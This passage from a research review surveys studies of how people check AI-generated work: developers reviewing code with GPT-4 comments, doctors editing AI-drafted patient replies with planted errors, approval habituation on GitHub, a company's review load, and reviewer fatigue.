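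Tufano and colleagues found that the developers concentrated on the lines mentioned in the AI comments. Together, the 24 reviews without AI comments covered 484 different lines, and the 24 with GPT-4's comments covered 371. When several people review a program, it helps if they look in different places, but shared AI comments seem to make their reviews more alike.

Automation bias is one explanation. The developers may also have spent effort reading and checking comments and had less left for searching the code. Comments from people can also steer reviewers. In an earlier experiment that Tufano and colleagues describe, existing comments helped reviewers find particular types of bug they would otherwise have missed. In another, reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first.

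The comments did not save time either. Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments took an average of 14 minutes longer, though the medians differed by only five minutes and neither difference was statistically significant. Even perfect comments did not save time, apparently because the developers had to understand each one and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automatic comments only after they have finished their own search.

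The finding of "no improvement" is imprecise because each condition had just 24 reviews. The estimated effect of GPT-4's comments on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them.

The tool is also out of date. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a caution against trusting AI reviews too much, but its measurements show rapid progress. The researchers gave AI reviewers 1,000 past changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best system in February 2026 identified the bug in its top five comments in 47.7% of cases, and the best in July did so in 71.9%. Performance fell sharply on a company's private code, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

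The two sets of bugs are too different to compare directly, but the figures can illustrate how better comments might change the outcome. In the earlier experiment, developers who saw GPT-4's comments found roughly one in seven of the planted bugs that the comments had missed. If developers did the same with a tool that finds 72% of bugs, they would catch about another 4% of the bugs, for a total of 76%. If they instead searched as well as developers without comments, and found half of the remaining bugs, the total would be 86%.

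On these assumptions, a distracted reviewer with a good tool would find more faults than an unaided reviewer, who finds 50%. But the team would still miss about ten faults in every hundred that an attentive reviewer would have caught. The tool cannot detect these faults, so running it again would be unlikely to help.

### Doctors and faulty drafts

The clearest experimental evidence on AI-written documents comes from a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Unlike the code experiments, it gave professionals AI-drafted work containing errors and recorded which errors they left uncorrected.

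The researchers recruited 20 practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area, from 13 clinics according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Each doctor saw 18 messages of the kind that patients send through a clinic's website, along with an AI-generated draft reply to each. The doctors could edit a draft before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Fourteen of the drafts had no planted error and four had a serious one. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors, which would have required different kinds of checking:

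| Error in the draft | What a doctor would probably need to catch it |
| --- | --- |
| A misspelled medication name | Close reading of the draft |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | A careful reading of the patient's message, and suspicion of a clot |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | A careful reading of the message, and suspicion of diabetes |

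The two missed diagnoses were the most dangerous. A clot in a leg vein can break off and block blood flow to the lungs. Diabetic ketoacidosis occurs when the body has too little insulin and burns fat instead of sugar, which makes the blood acidic. It can kill a child who is not treated quickly. Its early signs include vomiting and stomach pain, so a reply about a stomach virus sounds reasonable.

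epocrates reports that, for each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to make an adequate correction. On average, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five dealt with the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four errors.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without fixing the problem. A hospital therefore cannot treat an edit as proof that a doctor checked the medical content, because the doctor may only have added a greeting or shortened a sentence and left in advice that could have killed the patient.

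In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 80% said it reduced their mental workload. Fifteen of the 20 doctors considered the drafts safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one faulty message, at least 14 of those 15 had done so, presumably without knowing it. A doctor's belief that a tool is safe is therefore weak evidence if she never learns what she missed.

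Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. They also mention automation bias, fatigue from heavy workloads, and the difficulty of thinking of another diagnosis once a plausible one is on the screen. The doctors' replies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, which would call for different remedies. An exhausted doctor needs fewer messages to answer, whereas one who has trouble thinking of alternatives to the draft's diagnosis might do better to read the patient's message before seeing any draft.

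The similar numbers of misses are surprising because the errors were so different. Anyone reading the draft closely could notice a misspelled drug name, but catching the ketoacidosis required a doctor to question a plausible answer. Many doctors may not have read closely enough for the type of error to matter. But some may have noticed the misspelling and left it because they thought the patient would know which drug they meant. A group of 20 is also too small to reveal moderate differences in how often doctors missed each error.

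### How much the doctors' results can prove

The simulation's most serious limitation is that no doctors answered the same messages without AI drafts, so nobody knows how many of the 20 doctors would have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own. The NASA cockpit experiment did include an unaided group.

The answer could differ a lot for each error. A doctor typing her own reply could also misspell a drug name, but she probably wouldn't make the same slip as the draft. She might give outdated vaccine advice if she had not kept up with the guidance. She might also miss the clot or the ketoacidosis, since doctors sometimes miss diagnoses, especially from a few lines of text. If ten of the 20 would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided, the draft would account for only five of the 15 failures, but if two would have missed it, the draft would account for 13.

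The simulation does directly support the narrower claim that an organisation relying on its doctors to catch errors in AI drafts should not assume they will catch most of them. This holds however the doctors would have performed without AI, because the errors were already in the drafts and the review was supposed to remove them.

With only 20 doctors, the exact miss rate is uncertain. If they were a random sample, 13 misses would be compatible with a true miss rate between about 43% and 82%, and 15 misses with a rate between about 53% and 89%. Even 43% would be too high for review to count as a reliable check on serious errors. But the sample was not random, as all the doctors came from one region. Those willing to take part in a study of AI drafts may also have been unusually fond of technology or unusually tired of messages.

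The share of faulty drafts, four out of 18 (22%), was also artificial. A real drafting tool might make serious errors much less often, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that doctors would then miss a larger share of them. Doctors at a clinic that got a bad draft every day might instead become more suspicious. The simulation tested only one error rate, so it cannot show which of these would happen.

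It also cannot show how many patients would receive a faulty message, because that depends on how often the tool errs, how often doctors use its drafts, and how many errors they miss. Suppose a hospital's tool writes 10,000 drafts and doctors use 2,000 of them. If 1% of the used drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss two-thirds of the errors, about 13 faulty messages go out. If 5% contain one, about 67 do.

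Only the two-thirds figure in that calculation comes from the simulation, and it may be different in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live trials used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use, so they were not accepting everything the tool gave them. But the simulation showed that doctors can edit a draft without removing the error.

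A randomised trial could fill several of these gaps by assigning some doctors to write their own replies, some to edit correct drafts and some to edit drafts with planted errors. Comparing doctors who had faulty drafts with those who wrote their own replies would show how many mistakes the drafts caused. Comparing doctors who had correct drafts with that same group would show how much the tool helps when it works, which a hospital needs to know to weigh the benefits against the errors. Varying the share of faulty drafts between groups would also test whether rarer errors are harder to catch.

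### Comparing the code and medical results

The doctors and programmers had different reviewing tasks, so their miss rates of two-thirds and one-half, respectively, do not show that doctors are worse reviewers or that AI documents are more dangerous than code.

| | Khojah and colleagues | Tufano and colleagues | Biro and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote the work | People, with some passages labelled as AI | Mostly people, with AI comments in some reviews | An AI system |
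| Reviewers | 32 software practitioners | 29 developers | 20 primary care doctors |
| Typical share of planted faults missed | Not scored | Half, with or without GPT-4's comments | About two-thirds |
| Comparison group | Same code without the label | Same programs without AI comments | None |

The programmers in the experiment with AI comments only had to find problems. The doctors had to check the drafts and also produce satisfactory replies, and each draft was already a finished reply. A reviewer who is looking for faults will probably find more of them than a reviewer who mainly wants to answer a patient. Many real approvals of code resemble the doctors' task, because the reviewer also wants the change to go out.

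Programmers also had much more time than a working doctor could have. Without AI comments, they spent an average of 42 minutes on one small program and still missed half the planted problems. At that pace, a doctor would need more than 12 hours to answer 18 messages. Reviewers in the eye-tracking experiment had at most ten minutes per file, which is closer to how people review small changes at work, but the experiment did not count the problems they missed.

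The kinds of error differed too. The hexadecimal fault was visible on the screen, and a programmer could expose it by running the program on one number. The doctors could not test their drafts this way, and two of the four drafts were dangerous because of what they left out. Code can also leave out something important, such as a safeguard against charging a customer twice. If the planted code faults had been mainly missing safeguards, the programmers might well have missed them at a rate closer to the doctors'.

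The stakes were low in every experiment, since no patient received the messages and nobody depended on the stopwatch. A doctor treating a real child may read more carefully than one with a fictitious patient, but she may also have a full waiting room and nobody observing her, which could make her less careful. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how many errors reviewers miss in a clinic or in code that handles real payments.

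A requester who asks a coding agent for a change and approves the result alone is in much the same position as the doctors. She too receives finished, plausible work that nobody else will read, and she wants to move on to the next task. The doctors' results give her some reason to be wary of her own approval. But she has automated tests, which the doctors lacked, and none of these code experiments measured how many of the agent's mistakes she would miss.

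## Records of live review on GitHub, in companies and in hospitals

Experimenters who plant errors know what reviewers could have found, but in live work nobody knows how many faults there were. Live records do have the advantage that the reviewers have real deadlines and real users, and the logs can cover many months and thousands of approvals. However, the logs contain only what the software saved, such as who approved a change, how many comments they wrote and when, so researchers have to infer how careful the review was.

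### Whether reviewers approve more with practice

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation among people who review coding agents' work on GitHub. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that five coding agents submitted between January and July 2025. All the projects had at least 100 stars, which are user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity. They concentrated on 400 people who had each reviewed agents' work at least ten times and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total, with a median of 17 each.

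The researchers put each person's reviews in date order, split them at the midpoint and compared the two halves. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Because this compares each reviewer with themselves, the rise cannot simply come from lenient reviewers replacing strict ones. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

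Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into tenths, according to how far along each one came in its reviewer's own sequence. The gap between the first and last tenths is wider than the gap between halves:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
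| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The paper gives the same figures, 11.2% and 5.6%, for requests for changes in the early and late halves. Averaging the tenths in each half gives about 9% and 7%, so the fall between halves was probably smaller than the paper reports.

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. This interval includes time when nobody is reading the request, so the increase does not show that reviewers took more care. Yu and colleagues suspect that requests waited longer and then got less active reading, but GitHub does not log reading time, so this remains a guess.

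Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the overall pattern. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' work deserved more trust, given in to pressure from a growing backlog, or become habituated and stopped looking as hard. They favour habituation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to comment less (a correlation of −0.56). Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review than before, while those with a stable rate wrote about as many.

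This evidence is weaker than it looks because of how GitHub records reviews. A reviewer can approve, ask for changes or only comment, and she may do several of these on the same pull request. Most reviews in this sample were comments only. Suppose she comments on an agent's change, comments again on the revised version and then approves it. Her approval rate is one in three reviews, or 33%. If a later change needs only one round of comments before she approves it, her rate for that change is one in two, or 50%. Her approval rate has risen and her comments have fallen, but her standards may be the same. Part of the correlation therefore comes from how the approval rate is calculated.

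### Controls, and the missing measure of quality

Yu and colleagues tried to rule out several other explanations. To separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time passing, they fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the number of reviews so far and the date. More experience predicted more approval for 65% of reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46%. But the number of reviews and the date always rise together, and a model fitted to about 17 reviews cannot separate their effects very well.

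The typical size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed over the period, so shorter changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. The changes could still have become easier to approve in other ways. For example, someone who uses an agent for months may learn which tasks it handles well and stop giving it the others.

A more informative check used 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for people's. The rate for people's work had fallen to 29.1% by June, and the rate for agents' work reached 41.7% in July, so reviewers had evidently not become more lenient in general.

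That result could be explained by reviewers becoming habituated to agents, but it could equally be explained by the agents improving. All four main agents in the sample received updates during 2025. The researchers also found similar rises of nine or ten points for Copilot, Codex and Devin among people who had reviewed more than one agent. They take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, rather than one particular agent. But several agents improving in the same months would produce the same pattern, and this comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairings.

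The study doesn't measure whether the approved code was any good, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and none of these controls can replace that measure. The reviewers were right to relax if the share of approved changes that later proved faulty stayed level or fell, but they were missing more if it rose. The fall in comments doesn't show which happened, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

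### What the follow-up revised

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) examined the same 400 reviewers to test whether a reviewer's language becomes thinner before she starts approving more. If it did, a company could use the wording of comments as an early warning. The paper again found a rise in approvals (30.5% to 36.6% when every reviewer counts equally), but its results did not support using wording as an early warning.

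The researchers scored 10,104 comments for variety of vocabulary, information content, references to specific code and requests for action. None of the four measures declined with experience. Comments also stayed the same length, at about 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. The fall in words per review in the original study therefore seems to come almost entirely from people writing fewer comments, since 0.79 comments per review at 17.5 words each is about 14 words. That their comments stayed as detailed as before suggests they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

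A subtler method did find a change. The researchers used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the distance between each reviewer's early and late comments. The average distance was 0.444, compared with 0.330 when they shuffled the same person's comments at random. But the comments changed in different ways for different reviewers, and switching from reviewing tests to reviewing documentation would also have changed a reviewer's comments. A program that used these distances to guess whether a batch of comments came from a reviewer's later period scored 0.74 on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 0.71 for always guessing "later".

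Where wording changed, it tended to change after approval did, contrary to the claim in some earlier preprints that language changes first. For one of the original controls, the first paper reported falling approval of human-written work, whereas the follow-up found no clear direction. That result still makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general. The follow-up also calls the overall shift small and says that better agents could account for some of it.

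### More review, but often by the requester

A second analysis of GitHub seems to contradict the first. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, collected the full history of 2,860 public projects up to February 2026, including more than 2.5 million pull requests. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of agents' pull requests without any human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-written pull requests.

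The median time from opening to merging for agents' work rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, while the median for human work rose from about five hours to eight. Projects seem to have chosen which changes to merge without review, since 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed across the period, compared with only 25% of their bug fixes.

These figures show whether anyone reviewed the change, and the picture is less reassuring when one asks who did. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by the people who took part in the review, averaging across projects:

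| Who reviewed it | Agent-written | Human-written |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who opened it or invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The figure in the top row is much higher than 12% because it covers the whole period, including the early months when most agents' work went unreviewed, and because it gives every project equal weight, regardless of size.

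How the second row is counted can reverse the result. If the requester counts as an independent reviewer, the lower three rows add up to 65.5% for agents' pull requests, compared with 48.0% for human ones. If the requester counts as the author, only the bottom two rows count, and the agents' share drops to 25.4%, about half the human rate.

Counting the requester as a reviewer and counting her as the author are both defensible, but they suit different purposes. She did not write the code, so she may notice the agent's slips, but she will not catch a mistake in her own request because she will check the result against the same misunderstanding. An auditor who wants to know whether one person could push a harmful change through alone should count her as the author.

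*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, supports the more worrying count. It found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 74.6% in the table above (the sum of the first two rows). It also found that contributors with little previous ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

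### How both GitHub studies can be right

Agarwal and colleagues point out that their trend is the opposite of what habituation would predict. But they counted how many pull requests got any review, whereas Yu and colleagues looked at what happened within reviews, so more pull requests can get reviewed even as each review becomes less thorough.

A hypothetical project receives 100 agent pull requests in each of two periods. In the first, people review 50 and write 1.01 comments per review, or about 50 in total. In the second, they review 88 and write 0.79 comments per review, or about 70 in total. The rates come from two different samples, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a project could give agents' work more attention overall even as each reviewer gave less to each change.

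The studies also cover different people and months. Yu and colleagues' data stop in July 2025, when the decline in unreviewed merges was only beginning. They followed people who had already reviewed agents' work many times, while Agarwal and colleagues' figures include everyone who reviewed it at least once. A project that recruits new, stricter reviewers could review a larger share of its merges even as its experienced reviewers become less strict.

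Counts of review comments vary with the method. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50.2% of agents' pull requests got no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments on average than human ones. These findings are compatible if most agents' pull requests get no comments and a minority start very long discussions. The average number of comments is therefore a poor guide to how closely people read the typical change.

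A company that only compares review of AI-written work with review of human work could also miss a decline in both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for non-AI work fell towards the rate for AI-assisted work.

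### A company that doubled its output

Public projects depend heavily on volunteers, so they may be a poor guide to workplaces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal records of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told each engineer to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

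The company reached that point in the tenth month. The 564 developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not explain all of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, to remove changes that affected everybody, they estimated that AI use had raised output by a factor of about 1.46. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the higher count did not come from smaller pull requests.

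Total volume grew even more, to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, because the company also had more people submitting changes. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages understate what happened, because the total was growing so fast. Applying them to every 100 pull requests at the start, and the 310 that took their place, gives roughly these numbers:

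| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of comments people wrote rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. But nearly all the extra work was either approved without comment or not reviewed by a person at all, and the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

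This looks much like the pattern on GitHub, with more approvals and fewer comments per review, but here the workload is an obvious cause. A reviewer with twice as many changes and the same hours could behave like this without becoming more trusting. The automated reviewers may also have raised some of the points that people used to raise, leaving people less to add. An approval without comments also doesn't prove that nobody read the change.

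Reviewers did not treat AI-written work more casually than other work. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The decline in review at this company therefore affected AI-written and other work alike, as it did at the 224 AI organisations.

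Changes that got a commented human review were not merged faster either. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first edit to merging before the boom, 114 hours at its peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal case. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and it had many new projects, where AI use brought the clearest gains. In code from before 2022, the estimated gain was 12% and statistically uncertain. A bank with decades-old systems would probably not see the same doubling, but its reviewers might still face the same pressure if its managers set the same target.

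### What merge and revert rates miss

The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to have risen if thinner review had let many more faults through. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they do not claim that quality held up in general.

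The merge rate says the least. It records how often reviewers let changes in, so it will look healthy if they stop objecting.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem after merging and decides that undoing the change is the best response. Teams often repair the faulty change instead, especially if other code already depends on it, and the repair is logged as a bug fix. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their former level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

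Developers opened a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. The check covers only the same developer's fixes in the same part of the codebase, so it would miss a colleague's repair or a fault that surfaced a month later.

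A steady revert rate can also hide a rise in the number of faults. If a company triples its number of changes and still reverts 1% of them, its users meet three times as many faults of the kind that lead to reverts. The log also does not show how serious each fault was, because undoing a misspelled button and undoing a change that charged customers twice each count as one revert.

Security holes and hard-to-maintain code may not show up in revert rates for years, if ever. There had hardly been time to find such problems in changes merged during the study's last months. A convincing measure would count the incidents, customer complaints and repairs that each approved change caused, weighted by the harm done.

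Another option is to count the problems found during review. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, reports 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request and 6.45 per human-written one, about 1.7 times as many. The company benefits if customers believe that AI-written code needs more checking, so its figure needs independent confirmation. AI-written pull requests can also be longer, which would raise the count per pull request. At He and colleagues' company, the median was 66 lines for AI-labelled changes and 41 for others, a ratio of 1.6. If CodeRabbit's sample had a similar difference in length, the number of issues per line would be nearly the same for both groups. Even an accurate count of issues found during review would not show how many faults got past the reviewers.

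### The time that drafted replies take in hospitals

Hospital software logs when a clinician opens a message, starts a reply and sends it, so researchers know more about how long review takes in hospitals than on GitHub. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages at a New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The software offered a draft reply to each message, and clinicians could start from it or write their own.

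Clinicians started from the draft in 19.4% of cases. Their median response time was 331 seconds when they used the draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch, a difference of 24 seconds, or about 7%. The drafts were not randomly assigned. Clinicians presumably used them when they suited the message, and those messages may have been easier to answer anyway, so the tool's true effect could be smaller.

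Clinicians also spent time on drafts they did not use. The published paper, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), covers 75 healthcare professionals and notes that the tool drafted replies even to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading both the patient's message and the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. The researchers could not tell from the logs how often clinicians read a draft they did not use.

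Clinicians use about 19 of every 100 drafts and save 24 seconds on each, or just under eight minutes in total. By a rough calculation, they would lose that whole saving if they spent an average of six seconds looking at each of the 81 or so they leave unused. A 60-word draft takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so reading four in ten of the unused drafts would be enough.

Other hospital studies also found that drafts shift time from writing to reading. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who began with a blank reply took a median of 34 seconds to read before acting and 88 seconds to write. Those who kept at least a tenth of the draft took 53 seconds to read and 74 to write. The total times, 157 and 153 seconds, were not significantly different. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*,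 doctors' median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds after they got the tool. Among doctors who never had the tool, it rose from 21 to 22 seconds. An early five-week pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, although the clinicians said the work felt less burdensome.

None of these timings shows whether clinicians caught errors. The additional 19 seconds of reading in the first comparison is enough time to read about 75 words once, but not to open the patient's record and check a dose. A hospital that judged its drafting tool by speed would also reward the clinicians who checked least.

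### Editing time that nobody measured

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dartmouth, used differences between texts to estimate how much clinicians would edit AI drafts. The researchers did not time anyone, though headlines about the study in July 2026 suggested that AI drafts could slow doctors down.

The 146,000 conversations cited with the study were real exchanges between patients and clinicians, but the researchers used about 144,000 of them to train models. They tested the drafts on three much smaller sets, two with 300 messages each and one with 100. For one of the 300-message sets, they paid clinicians to write ideal replies to real patient messages without the usual time pressure.

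They then broke each clinician's reply into sentences and used a language model to look for the same content in the AI draft. Content in both versions counted as a match, content only in the clinician's reply as something she would have to add, and content only in the draft as something she would have to delete. This gives three scores:

precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

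F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the clinician writes four sentences and the draft has ten, only one of which matches, precision is 1/10, recall is 1/4, and F1 is about 0.14. The real drafts scored about as low. With simple instructions, their precision averaged 0.07 and their recall 0.26 on the paid clinicians' replies, so about 93% of a draft's content did not appear in the clinician's reply, and the draft covered only about a quarter of that reply. Even the best training method raised the average F1 only from 0.10 to 0.14.

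Those averages come from three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so they probably understate what the best current systems can do. The drafts scored better on a looser comparison, which measured only whether the two replies covered the same kinds of content, such as reassurance or a plan for tests. The F1 score on that comparison was 0.58.

Converting any of these scores into minutes requires assumptions that may well be wrong. Seegmiller and colleagues give additions and deletions equal weight, but a doctor can delete a paragraph in a second and may need a minute to write a new one. She might also keep a harmless sentence that she would never have written. Clinicians also differ from one another, so the researchers collected three clinicians' replies to each of 40 messages for comparison. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase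 Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the team has left measuring actual editing time to future work. The team claims that its own training method reduces editing by 26%, but this figure is also an estimate from text.

Still, the low scores help to explain why clinicians in New York ignored four drafts in five. The study also found that the drafts often left out questions the clinician would have asked the patient, which matters more for safety than for speed. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and wrote that her nausea would not go away. The AI draft suggested changes to her diet, but her doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. A busy doctor who started from the draft might never have thought to ask that, yet the text score counts the missing question as one sentence to add, like a missing greeting.

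## What reviewers report about workload, fatigue and checking

Review logs show more approvals and fewer comments over time, but researchers cannot tell from the logs whether a reviewer was exhausted, had lost interest or found little wrong. To learn the reasons, they have to ask reviewers or read what reviewers write about their work.

### Three meanings of fatigue

People who complain of review fatigue may mean any of three problems. A reviewer can tire within a session and read the last change of the afternoon less carefully than the first. Her queue can grow for weeks because changes arrive faster than her team can read them. Or she can lose interest in her job when it changes from writing code to checking it.

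Tiredness, long queues and dull work need different remedies. A break helps with tiredness, but the reviewer returns to a longer queue. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue but wouldn't make the work more interesting.

Burnout overlaps with workload, fatigue and checking, and researchers measure it more often than any of them. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, asks in its *Survey Questions* whether people have felt burned out, indifferent or cynical towards their work, or ineffective in the last three months. A programmer could say yes because of her review queue or a bad manager.

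Survey questions for reviewers are mostly about time, so the answers are most informative about the review queue. Evidence about whether reviewers tire during a session or lose interest comes mainly from comments in blogs and forums. Agarwal and colleagues quote one programmer who felt more drained after reading AI-written code for a few hours than after writing code for twice as long.

### A theory built from blogs and forums

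That remark is one of thousands that Agarwal and colleagues used to build a theory of how coding agents change review. They turned to practitioners' opinions because their own GitHub data could support opposite conclusions about independent review.

The researchers collected 38,709 public documents, about four-fifths of them Reddit threads and the rest web articles. To avoid favouring one side, they paired each web search with its opposite, such as one for how AI is changing review and one for why review has not changed. They used a language model to discard documents that were not really about code review, and kept only those from 2025 and 2026. They then randomly sampled 3,100 of the roughly 9,100 remaining documents (1,837 threads and 1,263 articles).

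Three AI coders then labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. One had neutral instructions, one looked for ways AI might damage review, and one for ways it might help. They produced 4,838 distinct labels. When the researchers used a model to extract causes and effects from these labels, it returned 15,029 statements, most of them shallow or repetitive, so they built the theory by hand and used the model to search for quotations that supported or contradicted each step.

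The finished theory links 26 constructs, such as the load on reviewers and the depth of their reading, through 67 relationships. In 64 of these, an increase in one construct raises or lowers another. The other three are contested, including whether fully automated review makes code better or worse.

In the theory, a heavier load makes reviewers read less deeply, both directly and by reducing their motivation. It also shifts their working time from writing code to reviewing it, which reduces motivation further. Because the theory treats fatigue as part of motivation, it does not distinguish an exhausted reviewer who cares about the work from a rested one who is bored with it. A study testing these links would have to measure fatigue and motivation separately.

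The sample of 3,100 documents is large, but it consists of opinions. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it over-represents vocal early adopters, that some of the documents promote products, and that some may be AI-written. They present the theory as a proposal that still needs testing.

### Polish, suspicion and missing reasons

The theory includes two opposing effects. One is that polished code makes reviewers less careful. Suppose an agent writes the change that gives each payment a unique number. The code is tidy and the names make sense, so the reviewer approves it within minutes, saving time only by checking it less closely.

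If the reviewer instead distrusts AI-written code, she reads every line as if a confident but inexperienced colleague had written it. She asks, for example, what happens if the bank takes the money but its reply is lost. This takes longer, but she should find more faults. Polished output also makes reviewers less suspicious, while seeing an AI system give different answers to the same request makes them more so. The same reviewer could therefore become warier after an incident and more trusting after a month of clean changes.

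Suspicion is only one reason for the extra effort. Even a reviewer who trusts the agent has to work out why the payments need a number, because no person reasoned it through and she has nobody to ask. According to the theory, not having these reasons makes review slower, less effective and less motivating.

Suspicious reviewers spend the extra time looking for faults, while reviewers who lack the reasons for a change spend much of it working out what a human author could have told them in a sentence. A team that only sees its reviews getting longer cannot tell which is happening. It could find out by attaching a written explanation to half of its agents' changes and planting faults in both halves. If reviewers finished the explained changes sooner and still found as many of the planted faults, the missing reasons were probably causing much of the delay.

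The experiment with false AI labels supports the first part of the suspicion path, the extra time, but leaves open whether suspicion improves detection.

Under the theory, a temporary overload could also have lasting effects. A reviewer who skims a change learns little about that part of the code, so she is less able to judge the next change to it. Even if the queue later shrinks and she has more time, she will still lack the knowledge she would have gained by reading carefully.

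### Complaints about "AI slop"

In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) looked more closely at the complaints. In September 2025 they searched the technology forum Hacker News and three programming communities on Reddit for the exact phrase "AI slop", a popular term for low-quality AI-generated content. They analysed 1,154 posts from 12 Reddit threads and three pages of Hacker News results.

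The researchers labelled the posts by 15 recurring themes, such as the burden on reviewers and the loss of trust between colleagues. Claude Code applied the labels, and one researcher checked them all over four rounds and changed 234. The final set had 1,603 labels.

The most relevant theme for reviewers is that a change can take much less effort to produce than to check. Someone can generate 2,000 lines of code in a few minutes and leave a colleague to find out whether they work. Some reviewers suspected that they were the first person to read the code. Others complained that requesters pasted review comments back into the AI system, so the reviewers were in effect writing its prompts.

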